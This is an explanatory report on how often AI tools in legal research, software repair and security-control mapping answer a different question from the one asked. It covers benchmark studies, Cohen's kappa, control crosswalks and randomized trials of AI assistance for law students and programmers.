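Answers to the wrong question could fall into any of the three columns, so the last column does not measure how often they occurred. It combines accurate answers to another question with refusals, which a lawyer notices immediately. Ask Practical Law AI has such a high figure there partly because it searched only articles by Thomson Reuters's own editors, and it refused to answer most of the false-premise questions. An answer that relied on another state's law would normally count as hallucinated, and one that dealt correctly with only part of the question could count as accurate.

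The study's analysis of causes allows a rough estimate for one of the routes. An inapplicable authority, meaning one from the wrong jurisdiction, statute or court or one that a court had overruled, contributed to 38% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations and 23% of Westlaw's. Multiplying these shares by each tool's hallucination rate gives about 6% to 8% of all questions for each tool. Failure to retrieve the most relevant sources contributed to hallucinations on 7% or 8% of questions, but the two groups overlap, so these percentages should not be added.

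Those figures are several times the 2% in the extension of Lijo's example. But Magesh and colleagues chose difficult questions, more than a third of which depended on jurisdiction or date. Some of the answers also contained false statements that a careful statement check would catch. The rate of errors that only a question check could find was probably lower, though we can't tell from the published figures by how much.

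The tools were most accurate on questions with a false premise. Agreement with a user's mistake contributed to 6% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations and none of Westlaw's. When asked for a case showing that careless government action can violate the right to due process, Lexis+ AI explained that only intentional action can. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that when people without lawyers ask for help, the model will probably accept their mistaken ideas about the law and build on them, but it does not measure how often this happens. How well a tool corrects a mistake may depend on the kind of mistake. One of the 22 test questions rested on the premise that a pedestrian could commit theft by blocking sunlight from a solar panel, and most clients' misunderstandings are harder to recognise.

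These results may still apply to newer models. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a comparison of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of hallucinated citations did not fall consistently. GPT-5.1 hallucinated citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. The comparison covers only citations, so answers to the wrong question could have become more or less common over the same period.

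### Whether newer legal tests score responsiveness

Vals AI gave 200 questions from law firms to ChatGPT, three legal research products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and lawyers working without generative AI. Evaluators who did not know where each answer came from scored it on accuracy (50% of the total), citations (40%) and presentation (10%). The AI products scored between 74% and 78%, and the lawyers scored 69%.

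Vals AI did not separately score whether an answer addressed the question asked. An answer to the wrong question should receive zero for accuracy, because that criterion covers every element of the question. It could still earn full marks for presentation and perhaps some for citations, since the guidance gives citations zero only if they neither match the reference answer nor support the response. The total score therefore does not distinguish a product that misunderstood the question from one that understood it but got the law wrong.

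The test also made some misunderstandings less likely, because the questions indicated which jurisdiction to search, as in "Search California primary law to answer this question", and the products rarely had to work this out. One question accidentally named the wrong jurisdiction. The lawyers and three of the four AI products identified the error and applied the right law, but Vals AI left this question out of the results. On 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, average scores were 14 points lower, although ChatGPT's did not fall.

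Vals AI also did not answer follow-up questions from the products it tested, so a product gained nothing by asking what kind of broker the user meant. The test is therefore a poor guide to tools that can ask for clarification, and asking may be the easiest way to prevent this kind of error. The test also does not update the 2024 results for Lexis and Westlaw. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* reports that the market leaders did not take part.

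*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) does test LexisNexis and Westlaw products, on state unemployment insurance law. It used 1,647 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a given state has a particular program. Always answering yes would have scored 50%. Westlaw's survey tool answered 58% correctly and LexisNexis's answered 64%. STARA, a research system that some of the same researchers had helped develop, reached 83%.

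These scores may somewhat understate the commercial tools' accuracy. US Department of Labor attorneys compiled the reference answers and missed some of the relevant laws. The researchers' corrections for this, which concentrated on STARA, raised its score to 92%. They also had to shorten the background to each question for Westlaw's tool, which accepted only 300 characters.

A yes-or-no test has no category for an answer that doesn't address the question. If a tool consults the wrong law, its mark depends on whether that law happens to lead to the correct yes or no. One question was whether states could recover overpaid food stamps by deducting them from unemployment benefits. For Alaska, Westlaw's tool answered yes and pointed to unrelated sections. The correct answer was no, so the tool was marked wrong. In a state where the correct answer was yes, it could have pointed to equally unrelated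 sections and received full credit.

Automated marking can have the opposite weakness. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) describes recent methods that divide an answer into separate claims and assess whether the retrieved documents support each one. This kind of statement check could give a perfect score to an accurate summary of the wrong doctrine if the tool had retrieved documents about that doctrine. Writing in Above the Law, Nicole Stone, a product director at the publisher Wolters Kluwer, which sells legal AI products, expects the same problem but offers no measurements.

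A marking scheme could treat these errors separately. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes judging each legal claim by whether the cited authority supports it for the relevant jurisdiction, date, court and stage of the case. An accurate statement of California law would then fail for a Florida client. Markers would still need to compare the answer with the original request to catch one that applied the right state's law to an issue the client had not raised.

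These tests do not show a trend either. *From Process to Evidence* notes that studies of legal AI have measured different tasks, including general hallucinations, errors in research tools and citation checking. In one study, law professors generally preferred AI answers on contract law to those of other professors. That finding is useful for teaching, but it does not necessarily mean the AI answers were reliable.

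### When software tests ask for something else

Code is usually marked automatically. A typical benchmark gives an AI system an *issue*, a description of a fault or missing feature in a real project, and runs tests on the system's fix. The tests often come from the project's original fix, so they can depend on choices that the issue doesn't specify.

Suppose an issue requires a shop's program to reject orders for a negative quantity. The original programmer's test looks for the exact message "Quantity must be positive". An AI system that has read only the issue writes code that rejects these orders with the message "Invalid quantity". The code does what the issue requires, but it fails because the test checks for wording that wasn't in the issue.

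A test can also check too little. If it covers only a quantity of −1, a repair that rejects −1 but accepts −2 will pass, though a maintainer who read the change would not merge it. Maintainers also consider things the tests may not cover, such as whether a change fixes the underlying cause, fits the rest of the program and will be easy to modify later. The share of AI repairs that pass the tests can therefore be higher or lower than the share that solve the stated problem, and higher than the share a maintainer would merge.

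An organisation choosing a coding tool can learn more by having maintainers read a sample of both the passes and the failures and compare each repair with the issue it was meant to fix. A badly matched test may have rejected good repairs, and some of the repairs that passed may be ones nobody would merge.

### A count of answers to another question

In *When Models Ignore Definitions*, Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026) counted answering a different question as a separate type of error. They wrote 30 short prompts about digital logic, the true-or-false rules behind computer circuits, and gave each one to Claude Haiku 4.5, ChatGPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. Some prompts changed the meaning of a familiar symbol. Others left out necessary information or contradicted themselves, and a correct response had to point this out or ask for clarification. Claude and ChatGPT each got 27 right, and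 Gemini got 24.

One prompt defined *AB* to mean "A or B", although in standard notation it means "A and B". ChatGPT and Gemini used the standard meaning. Claude followed the prompt's definition, but it rejected an unusual definition of a circuit component in another prompt. Gemini gave the clearest answer to a different question when a prompt presented a false "Reverse Absorption Law", A + AB = B. It treated the law as an equation to solve and concluded that A equals B. Claude and ChatGPT rejected the false law and supplied the correct one.

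The study reports errors both as percentages for each model and in a prompt-by-prompt list. The table below converts the percentages to counts and compares them with the list.

| Type of error | From the percentages | From the list of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored a definition in the prompt | 4 | 3 |
| Assumed a missing detail | 2 | 7 |
| Dropped a necessary condition | 2 | 1 |
| Answered another question | 1 | 1 |
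| Introduced an unrequested framework | 0 | 1 |
| No class given | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 12 | 14 |

The two accounts differ. The list has eight failures for Gemini, while Gemini's 80% score implies six. By the percentages, ignoring definitions was the most common error, as the study concludes, but in the list the models more often assumed a missing detail. In both accounts, only 1 of the 90 answers was classified as answering a different question.

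That class is narrow because it excludes answers in which the model replaces the prompt's definition with its own or fills a gap without saying so. Those answers also solve a different problem from the one set. Including them raises the count to 7 of 90 (about 8%) by the percentages and 11 of 90 (about 12%) by the list. Thota and colleagues designed the prompts as traps, so neither figure estimates how often this happens in ordinary work.

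The list also gives some idea of when a model asks before answering. One prompt asked for the logical "and" of one-half and one, which true-or-false logic does not define. Claude asked for clarification, ChatGPT set out several interpretations and Gemini chose one. Another prompt asked for the output of a memory circuit after a clock signal but did not specify which part of the signal triggered the circuit. All three models gave the standard answer without mentioning the omission. Models may be more likely to ask about a strange request than about an ordinary one with a missing detail, but there are too few prompts here to establish that.

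Repeating a request can expose some of these gaps. National Law Review's *Same Question, Different Answers* (2025) reports an experiment that ran each legal task 1,000 times on four AI models. On the more complex research tasks, every model gave consistent answers less than 26% of the time. The article recommends running a query several times and comparing the results. If a system reads "sponsor" as a property developer in one run and an investment firm in the next, the lawyer will notice the ambiguity. But repetition would not have helped with the memory circuit if the models had made the same standard assumption every time.

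### From test questions to a team's own work

A test question usually has to make sense to a stranger, but a request at work may depend on last week's meeting, a client's earlier emails or an abbreviation that only one department uses. How often a tool answers the wrong question will therefore depend on how a team writes its requests. A firm can remove one source of error by always stating the jurisdiction and date, but a team that uses many private terms adds another. Neither the 6% to 8% from the legal tools nor the 8% to 12% from the logic prompts can be applied to such a team, and both are even less informative about repairs to a large program.

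A team can estimate how often its own drafts answer a different question by comparing a random sample of them with the original requests. By the rule of thumb for clean audits, the team would need to find no such error in about 150 drafts to conclude that the rate is below 2%. Whoever makes the comparison must also know what the client or manager meant, and may have to ask.

The tests provide little evidence about whether a reviewer would notice errors. Magesh and colleagues' graders knew they were looking for errors and had detailed instructions for classifying them, advantages that a lawyer with a deadline lacks. Martin-Boyle and colleagues came closer to ordinary reading by asking ten scientists to comment on AI answers about the scientists' own papers. All ten noticed a misinterpretation of a paper without help. Only one mentioned invented citation details at first, but eight identified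 them when working through a checklist. The AI system was an older one, and the study did not establish how many errors each scientist could have found, so these numbers do not measure the share of errors a reviewer would miss.

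## Answers about the wrong control

A control framework is a numbered list of safeguards or criteria that auditors and customers use to judge an organisation's security. *SP 800-53*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), contains about 1,000 controls in 20 families, according to *SMSI* (Radaideh and Khreis, 2026). Each control is identified by its family's letters and a number, so PS-4 is the fourth control in Personnel Security and AC-2 is the second in Access Control. The international standard *ISO/IEC 27001* has an annex of 93 controls, grouped by theme and numbered from A.5 to A.8. For *SOC 2*, an accounting firm examines a company's own controls against numbered criteria such as CC6.2, so two companies can meet the same criterion with different safeguards.

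A *mapping*, or crosswalk, records which entries in one framework correspond to entries in another, so that a company can reuse evidence. Two linked entries rarely mean the same thing. *AppSec Core* (Farinha, 2026) lists the relationships that NIST's mapping programme allows: one entry can equal another, contain it, fall within it, overlap with it or have no relation to it. For example, ISO control A.5.18 covers granting, reviewing, changing and removing access rights, while PS-4 covers what happens when someone's employment ends. Both cover removing access, but the record of an access review is evidence only for A.5.18.

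Companies use AI for this work mainly because there is so much of it. IT-Grundschutz, the German government's security framework, has more than 7,500 requirements (Muth and Margraf, 2026, *Probabilistic Agents in Deterministic Audits*). A recent EU directive also requires thousands of small and medium-sized companies to show that they manage security risks. Customers send security questionnaires too, which a supplier often has to complete before they will sign a contract. Different customers ask the same questions in different words, so the supplier has to answer them many times. An AI tool can search the supplier's policies and earlier answers and draft a reply in minutes.

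### A leaver's account and a patient's record

Suppose the customer in the earlier example asks whether the supplier disables a departing employee's access within 24 hours. PS-4 covers this and lets each organisation set its own time limit. The AI system drafts this answer: "Under our account management control (AC-2), managers review every user account each quarter and remove accounts that are no longer needed." A reviewer could check it in six ways.

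| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| AC-2 exists in SP 800-53 | Pass |
| AC-2 requires periodic account reviews | Pass |
| The company's policy requires a review every quarter | Pass |
| Signed records show that the last four reviews took place | Pass |
| SP 800-53 lists AC-2 and PS-4 as related controls | Pass |
| The answer says how soon access ends after someone leaves | Fail |

Someone who leaves the day after a review could keep access for almost three months. The review records may also look good at a company that always disables accounts late. If the company takes 20 days to disable each account, most leavers' accounts will be closed by the next review, even though each was closed after the 24-hour limit. To answer the customer, the company needs the time each person left, from its personnel records, and the time it disabled that person's account.

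The reviewer can't tell from the control number alone whether the answer includes the deadline. Other parts of AC-2 require the company to tell account managers when a user leaves, so an answer that cites AC-2 could have included it. The reviewer has to reread the customer's question and check whether the answer gives a number of hours.

The same mistake can occur in code. A clinic's website lets patients log in and read their medical records. A patient changes the record number in the web address from 1041 to 1042 and sees someone else's record, because the program checks that the user has logged in but not that the record belongs to that user. The clinic asks an AI system to stop unauthorised access to records, and the system adds a second login step, a code sent to the patient's phone. The new step works and passes its tests, but the patient can still enter the code, change the number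 and see the other record.

The patch strengthens authentication, which establishes who the user is, but the fault was in authorisation, which determines what that user may see. A test that logs in as one patient, requests another patient's record and expects a refusal would expose the mistake. The reviewer should also run the test on the old code to confirm that it fails there. Checking only that the patch belongs to the right area of security could miss the mistake, because authentication and authorisation can fall within the same area, as they do in Farinha's model of software security.

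### What an accuracy figure can hide

Voicu (2026) argues that teams usually check AI-made control mappings by counting how many labels match a reference set, and that this figure can be misleading when most controls belong to one category. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published the article, *Validating LLM-Generated Control Mappings Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, in July 2026.

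Suppose an expert sorts 100 controls into 85 that prevent attacks and 15 that detect them. An AI system correctly labels 78 of the prevention controls and 7 of the detection controls. Its overall accuracy is 85%, the same as if it had labelled every control as prevention, and it has mislabelled more than half of the detection controls.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement, *p*, with the agreement expected by chance, *e*:

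κ = (p − e) / (1 − e).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In this example the AI system uses the prevention label 86 times, so *e* is 0.85 × 0.86 + 0.15 × 0.14, or about 0.75, and kappa is about 0.4. That is well above chance, so Voicu is too harsh in calling the same pair of figures, 85% and 0.4, near-random. However, the accuracy figure doesn't show how badly the system handles the rarer category.

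Voicu tested a language model by having it map 20 of the 243 control objectives in the Alliance's AI Controls Matrix to FAIR-CAM, a scheme that classifies controls by what they do, such as preventing a loss, correcting weak controls or supporting decisions. A policy on the security of AI training, for example, supports decisions by setting expectations, but a model that classifies the policy only by its subject, security, may label it as prevention.

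| Check | What it compares | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | The model's labels with a human expert's | Kappa 0.847 | Pass |
| Consistency | The labels with 82 rules about valid categories | No violations | Pass |
| Convergent validity | The labels with a route through published crosswalks | 7 of 11 agreed | Fail |
| Adversarial discrimination | Pairs with similar wording but different functions | 3 of 8 pairs correct | Fail |
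| Stability | Labels before and after rewording a control | 79% unchanged | Marginal |

The adversarial check, which is the most relevant to the leaver example, tested whether the model could distinguish controls that assess a threat from controls that resist one, even when their descriptions used mostly the same words. "Review former employees' access every quarter" and "disable former employees' access within 24 hours" would make a similar pair. The model failed most of the pairs in the check despite its high kappa, so correcting for chance does not reveal every systematic error. Kappa is an average over a sample that may contain few of the difficult cases.

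The test covered only eight pairs, so three correct answers are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 9% to 76%. Voicu also reports a higher kappa of 0.924, but three of the four raters behind it were runs of the same model, so it partly measures the model's agreement with itself. Only one human expert supplied labels. Voicu attributes the four disagreements in the crosswalk check to ambiguity in the crosswalks.

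Farinha found a more extreme case in earlier work on AppSec Core. A program had linked requirements from 31 sources to the AppSec Core model by similarity of meaning, and 97% of the items in one comparison agreed with an outside reference. But an item counted as agreeing if at least one of its links was in the same broad domain, out of ten, as one of its partner's links. When Farinha paired the items at random, agreement was still 97%. A stricter measure, which required both items to have the same best match, gave 10%.

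### Error rates in other studies

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 measure errors in this kind of work, and they measure different things. Muth and Margraf come closest to counting wrong-control answers. Their AI system assigned a fictional company's components, such as servers and laptops, to the IT-Grundschutz modules that list the relevant requirements. The best of five models, Claude 4.5 Haiku, found 102 of the 137 correct assignments but added 162 incorrect ones. The models also often confused related modules, such as the two for directory services, APP.2.1 and APP.2.2.

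The system did worse when it had to judge whether the company met each of 3,497 requirements. The best model was right 32% of the time. Answering "yes" to everything would have scored 82%, because the fictional company met most requirements. Muth and Margraf conclude that the models could not distinguish a document that mentions a safeguard from one that proves the company has put it in place.

*AI-Assisted Cybersecurity Policy Assessment* (Saha and Shukla, 2026) reports much better results on a narrower task. The system judged whether two organisations' written policies covered each of 1,007 SP 800-53 controls fully, partly or not at all. Using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, it disagreed with experts on about 9% of controls at one organisation and 15% at the other. When the same model received the policies without a separate search for relevant passages, it was wrong on 45% and 48%.

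Most of the stronger models' remaining errors involved partial coverage. Saha and Shukla give the example of a policy that requires periodic access reviews but doesn't say who performs them or how often. The passage is relevant to the control but doesn't fully satisfy it, so an AI system that treats a relevant passage as sufficient will report the safeguard as complete when part of it is missing.

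Smaller models make cruder mistakes. *ReCon* (Negi, Jain and colleagues, 2026) compared the judgments of eight models that run on an ordinary computer with those of certified auditors. The best model agreed with the auditors 81% of the time, but its success rates on compliant and non-compliant controls averaged 75%. Many of the models treated the ISO requirement in their instructions as part of the company's policy. One described a policy as covering data masking, which hides sensitive values, when the policy never mentioned it. A reviewer who looked for the passage in the policy would find this error.

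Farinha checked 30 of the program's links between frameworks and judged 63% of them wrong. In a sample of 30 links that Farinha had made with rules and manual review, 17% were wrong. Radaideh and Khreis tested text-matching models on 94 attack techniques, and the best model ranked a correct SP 800-53 control first for 45% of them. None of these studies measured how often an AI-written questionnaire answer describes a different control from the one the customer asked about.

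### Checking a mapping against a published crosswalk

One remedy is to let AI propose mappings and have fixed rules accept or reject them. *AspisAI* (Tsafac Nkombong, Dag and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that accepts a proposal only if both identifiers exist, the type of relationship is permitted and the link is consistent with NIST's published references. The system flags anything else as a probable hallucination. The paper gives no error rate for the AI's proposals, so the filter's benefit is unknown.

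Checking identifiers can catch simple mistakes. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) records corrections to seven crosswalk rows that had the wrong clause numbers for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. But its compilers could not check the ISO 27001 identifiers in the same crosswalk, because that standard is behind a paywall.

A published crosswalk may not exist. In Voicu's test, only 11 of the 20 controls had a route through one. Where a crosswalk does exist, the rules must define how closely a proposal has to match it. Tsafac Nkombong and colleagues compared seven of their framework's mappings with NIST's and found four exact matches. The other three led to different controls in the same ISO family, and the researchers did not count these as errors. A filter requiring exact matches would have rejected all three. One that accepted neighbouring controls could let through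 errors like the confusion between related modules that Muth and Margraf observed.

Neither filter would stop the answer about leavers, because AC-2 and PS-4 both exist and NIST lists them as related. The mapping between them is correct, but the answer uses the wrong control.

Another part of AspisAI suggests a better safeguard. Each of its rules lists the facts that the evidence must contain, and a missing fact counts as a failure. For PS-4, a company could require evidence of the longest time any employee kept access after leaving, with a limit of 24 hours. The quarterly review doesn't include that figure, so it would fail. However, someone has to write the rule from PS-4 rather than from the AI's answer, and the system still accepts whatever figure the company declares. When Tsafac Nkombong and colleagues tried to defeat their own system, it accepted unsubstantiated evidence.

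A team can give the AI system the applicable security requirements before it writes any code. Farinha reports that supplying requirements from Farinha's own manual raised the share of security tests passed on one benchmark from 77% to 93%. The tests cover only some weaknesses. In seven of the 23 tasks that became secure, the code then failed an ordinary test because it enforced a requirement the test was not designed for.

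An answer about the right control still does not show that the control works. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that a company can document a control faithfully and still design or apply it incorrectly. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the US software company SolarWinds held an ISO 27001 certificate and a SOC 2 report the whole time that attackers had compromised the system that built its software. To test the 24-hour rule, an auditor would choose names from the personnel department's list of leavers and check when each person's account closed.

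### Fabricated evidence and the Delve allegations

In March 2026, an anonymous author on Substack accused Delve, a start-up that sells AI tools for compliance work, of giving customers fabricated evidence, including records of board meetings and tests that never took place. Delve called the post misleading. It said that independent auditors issue the final reports, and that it gives customers templates for documenting their own processes, not ready-made evidence.

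The alleged conduct differs from a wrong-control answer and takes a different check to find. An invented log showing that every leaver lost access within 24 hours would answer the customer's question exactly, and a reviewer would have to compare it with the company's own system records to discover that it was false. The same comparison would confirm the quarterly review records, which are genuine, so a supplier that checked only for authenticity would still send them to the customer.

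## Timed trials with lawyers and programmers

In most of the tests so far, graders marked an AI system's answer as it stood. At work, someone can correct the draft before it goes out, but that takes time. Researchers measure both effects with randomized trials. They decide by chance who uses AI, or on which tasks, and then compare the time people took and the quality of the finished work.

A trial's result depends partly on when timing stops. If it stops when a junior lawyer hands in a memo, the measured time includes the junior's own checking but not the supervisor's, so the trial can report a time saving even if the supervisor later spends that time checking the memo.

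### Law students with GPT-4

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports what the researchers describe as the first randomized trial of AI assistance with legal analysis. They gave University of Minnesota law students four assignments typical of a junior lawyer's work, including drafting a complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit. Each of the 59 students who completed the trial watched about two hours of training videos, then used GPT-4 on two assignments and no AI on the other two.

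| Task | Minutes without AI | Minutes with GPT-4 | Time saved | Change in grade (4-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 161 | 122 | 24% | +0.17 |
| Contract | 70 | 48 | 32% | +0.24 |
| Employee handbook section | 37 | 29 | 21% | +0.07 |
| Client memo | 244 | 216 | 12% | −0.07 |

The time savings were statistically significant on all four tasks. The contract was the only task with a statistically significant change in grade, an increase of about two thirds of the step from a B to a B+.

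The students recorded their own time. Their instructions were to imagine a client sensitive to fees and to stop once they felt comfortable handing the work to a supervising lawyer. The recorded times therefore included any checking the students chose to do, but not the supervisor's review. GPT-4 saved 29 minutes on the client memo. If a supervisor needed 29 more minutes to check an AI-assisted memo than an ordinary one, the firm would save no time and would lose money, because a supervisor's time costs more. The trial did not measure how long the finished work took to check. The similar grades suggest that the AI-assisted memos were about as good as the others, but a supervisor would not know that before reading one.

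One investigator graded all the work on each task against a prepared rubric, without knowing who had used AI. An answer to the wrong question would presumably have lost marks, but the published results give only one overall grade per task, with no separate score for whether the work answered the question asked. Students also had little opportunity to make this kind of error, because the researchers supplied the legal elements for the complaint, the terms of the contract and the four cases for the memo. Only the handbook section, on employees' rights to take breaks to pump breast milk, required students to find the relevant federal and Minnesota law themselves.

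The trial took place in the summer of 2023, so it is weak evidence of how much time a current model would save. Its method is still useful, and Schwarcz used similar designs in two later trials.

### A retrieval tool and a reasoning model

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) tested two tools from 2024. Vincent AI, made by the legal research company vLex, uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), like the products Magesh and colleagues tested. OpenAI's o1-preview is a *reasoning model*, which works through a problem before it answers. In the trial, 127 students from two law schools each completed six tasks: two with Vincent, two with o1-preview and two without AI (Needham, 2025, *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI*).

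| Compared with no AI | Vincent AI | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Substantially faster | Substantially faster |
| Clarity, organisation and professionalism | Better | Better |
| Accuracy and analysis | Mixed effect on accuracy | Better legal analysis on three tasks |
| Hallucinations | About as many | More than with Vincent |

Work with AI was considerably better on four of the six tasks. The improvements came mainly in litigation. Work on the contract did not improve, although in the GPT-4 trial it had improved most. The two trials used different contracts and tools, so their results may not conflict, but a firm should be wary of judging from one trial whether AI is good at contracts.

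The hallucinations in this trial were escaped defects, because the students could have removed them before handing in their work. Work done with Vincent contained about as many hallucinations as work done without AI. Work done with o1-preview contained some extra ones, even though its legal analysis was better on half the tasks. Both tools made the work clearer and more professional, but a supervisor could not have inferred from its appearance that the citations were sound.

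Schwarcz and colleagues report productivity gains of 50% to 130% on five of the six tasks. Some accounts give other figures, probably from what appears to be an earlier version of *AI-Powered Lawyering*, whose abstract gives 38% to 115% for Vincent and 34% to 140% for o1-preview. These percentages are not reductions in working time. If productivity means work done per hour, a 50% gain cuts the time for a task by a third, and a 130% gain cuts it by 57%. If the measure also gives credit for better work, the time saved is smaller. The time savings in the GPT-4 trial correspond to gains of about 13% to 47% in work done per hour.

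The times covered the students' work on a task, including any checking they did, but not a supervisor's review. The graders scored accuracy, analysis, organisation, clarity and professionalism. A memo that answered the wrong question could lose marks for accuracy and analysis and still score well on the other three, as in the Vals AI test. Schwarcz and colleagues report that two law firms and the two law schools funded the trial, and that OpenAI and vLex provided free access to their tools but no money.

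### Understanding the law after using AI

A lawyer who lets AI summarise the law may understand it less well afterwards, and so be worse at noticing when a later draft goes wrong. Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz, four professors at the University of Minnesota, tested this with about 100 law students and published the results in April 2026. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, whose author commented on a draft of the study, quotes its instructions and time limits:

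1. Students had 75 minutes to read five sources on an unfamiliar area of property law and combine them into a memo explaining the legal rule. Half of the students used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and half used no AI.
2. All of the students then answered six multiple-choice questions in ten minutes, without AI or the sources.
3. They had 60 minutes to apply the rule to a client's situation in a second memo. They could consult their first memo but could not use AI.
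4. Finally, everyone had 20 minutes to revise the second memo with Gemini.

The students who used Gemini for the first memo finished sooner and improved their work by 50% to 70% compared with the other group, according to Minnesota Law's *Research Insights*. Once they no longer had the AI, their comprehension was no worse than the other group's and they wrote better second memos, although the researchers had expected them to do worse. The advantage in the second memo disappeared when the researchers controlled for the quality of the first. In an interview for the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz concludes that AI had helped the students understand the rule.

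The students still had their first memos in front of them when they wrote the second, so those who had used Gemini may also have done better because they had better notes. This would also explain why the advantage disappeared when the researchers allowed for the first memo's quality. On the multiple-choice questions, which students answered without notes, the researchers reported only that AI did no harm. The trial is therefore good evidence that early use of AI did not damage students' work over the following hour or so, but weaker evidence that it helped them learn.

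The 75 minutes included the time students spent checking Gemini's output. The researchers told them to upload the sources, ask Gemini for a rule, read the sources themselves, check the output against them and ask about anything unclear, so the results may not apply to someone who reads only the summary. The students also didn't have to find the right jurisdiction or the latest law, because the researchers had chosen the five sources.

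The assignment partly tested whether students answered the question asked. They had to write a single rule showing how its elements fitted together, and were warned not to merely summarise the sources. A student who accurately summarised each source in turn would have answered the wrong question. The reported results don't show how many students did this.

### A hurried revision

In the final 20 minutes, students with weaker memos tended to improve them, while some of the stronger memos got worse. Schwarcz suspects that students were tired at the end of a three-hour experiment and deferred too much to Gemini, which made small changes to wording that had been precise. Authors can easily miss such changes because they already know what they meant. Schwarcz calls this explanation speculation.

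Some of the pattern could have appeared without AI. A memo that got a high grade partly because the grader was generous will tend to get a lower grade next time, even if the memo hasn't changed, and one with an unluckily low grade will tend to rise. All the students revised with Gemini, so there was no comparison group revising by hand to show how much of the change came from this effect.

In the earlier trials, AI did not always make strong writers worse. With GPT-4, the weakest students gained most and the strongest gained little or nothing. Schwarcz says the trial of Vincent and o1-preview found benefits for high performers too. The problem may therefore be revising careful work under time pressure. In Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*, Schwarcz advises lawyers to limit their use of AI when tired or close to a deadline. This advice is sensible, but the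 trial did not compare tired students with rested ones.

Bednar and colleagues ran the experiment in the autumn of 2025. Midwest Frontier AI points out that Google released a newer Gemini model before they published the results.

### When the task is to check documents

In another trial, reported in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) asked 66 law students to review debt-collection cases from Los Angeles. The students' whole task was to check documents, so the time recorded was almost entirely checking time. In a default judgment, a court rules for the party that sued because the other party hasn't responded, so nobody is there to point out defects in the claim. The reviewer has to confirm, for instance, that the company sued within four years of the last payment and that a sworn statement supports the amount of the debt.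 A case file averages about 55 pages.

Some students used an AI assistant that recommended an answer for each legal requirement and highlighted the supporting passage or table in the case file. They took 25.9% less time on the average requirement than students without the assistant, and were 6.0% more accurate. The gains were greatest where students had to search through many documents. On these requirements, errors fell by up to 62% and time by up to 34%.

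In Lijo's model, a reviewer who can find defects more quickly will let fewer through and may also finish sooner. These results fit the model. But Worledge and colleagues compared the assistant with no assistant, not with one that gave recommendations without highlighting its evidence, so their results don't show how much the highlighting contributed.

An earlier trial by Nielsen and colleagues, which Worledge and colleagues summarise, comes closer to separating these effects. In it, 206 law students worked with legal complaints. AI highlighting reduced their time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone made them neither faster nor better. Unlike a highlighted passage, a summary is new text that a careful reader still has to compare with the source.

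Worledge and colleagues fixed the questions in advance, which made it hard for a student to review a case for the wrong thing altogether. An assistant could still highlight the wrong evidence, such as the debt's current balance instead of the balance when the original lender wrote it off. A student who relied on the wrong figure could still give the correct answer if the file met the requirement.

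The students had more time and resources than court staff, who spend about four minutes per case on average. Research assistants trained for the study took 14 minutes to apply its full guidelines. Court staff have less time to search, so the assistant might help them more than it helped the students, but they would also have less time to check its recommendations. The assistant used the court's requirements as of September 2025, so its information was probably about a year old by October 2026.

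### Practising lawyers

There is much less evidence on practising lawyers. Worledge and colleagues describe a test by Tan and colleagues in which four intellectual property lawyers used a specialised AI model to check dataset licences. The lawyers saved substantial time, but the study did not quantify the change in accuracy. Bloomberg Law's *Gen AI Cut Lawyers’ Drafting Time in Half, UK’s Ashurst Says* reports a larger exercise, in which the law firm Ashurst spent about five months measuring time saved, accuracy and quality among its own lawyers. The saving on a whole job depends on how much of it is drafting. If drafting took four hours of a ten-hour assignment, halving it would save two hours, or 20% of the total, provided checking took no longer than before.

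Schwarcz said in May 2026 that cost was the main obstacle to a trial with experienced lawyers, which would probably need about 100 of them for three hours each. He expects senior lawyers to gain more than students because they judge the quality of work better. The GPT-4 trial gives some reason to think the time savings would carry over to them, since faster and slower students saved roughly the same amount of time. But a student's speed is a poor proxy for twenty years of practice, and a specialist may need no help with questions that took the students hours. No randomized trial of practising lawyers with a 2026 model seems to have appeared.

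### Programmers working on their own projects

Early trials with programmers gave opposite results, depending in part on the work. Lijo reports that in a trial by Peng and colleagues, programmers using the coding assistant GitHub Copilot finished a well-defined task in 56% less time. In 2025 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a trial with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects. METR randomly chose which of 246 issues the developers could use AI on, and the developers took 19% longer on the issues where AI was allowed.

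The developers believed AI had made them faster. Lijo puts their error at about 40 percentage points, which means they thought they had saved roughly 20% of their time. Such an error is a serious problem for any organisation that estimates AI's benefits by asking its programmers.

The times covered the developers' work on each issue, including reading and correcting AI code, but not the time other people spent reviewing the resulting pull requests. METR also recorded how long developers spent fixing a pull request after review. For the 230 issues with this data, the average was 14.9 minutes when AI was allowed and 9.7 minutes when it was not. The difference could be due to chance. Time spent on fixes is also only a rough indication of quality, since a reviewer may ask for changes because the code solves the wrong problem or because a variable name is unclear.

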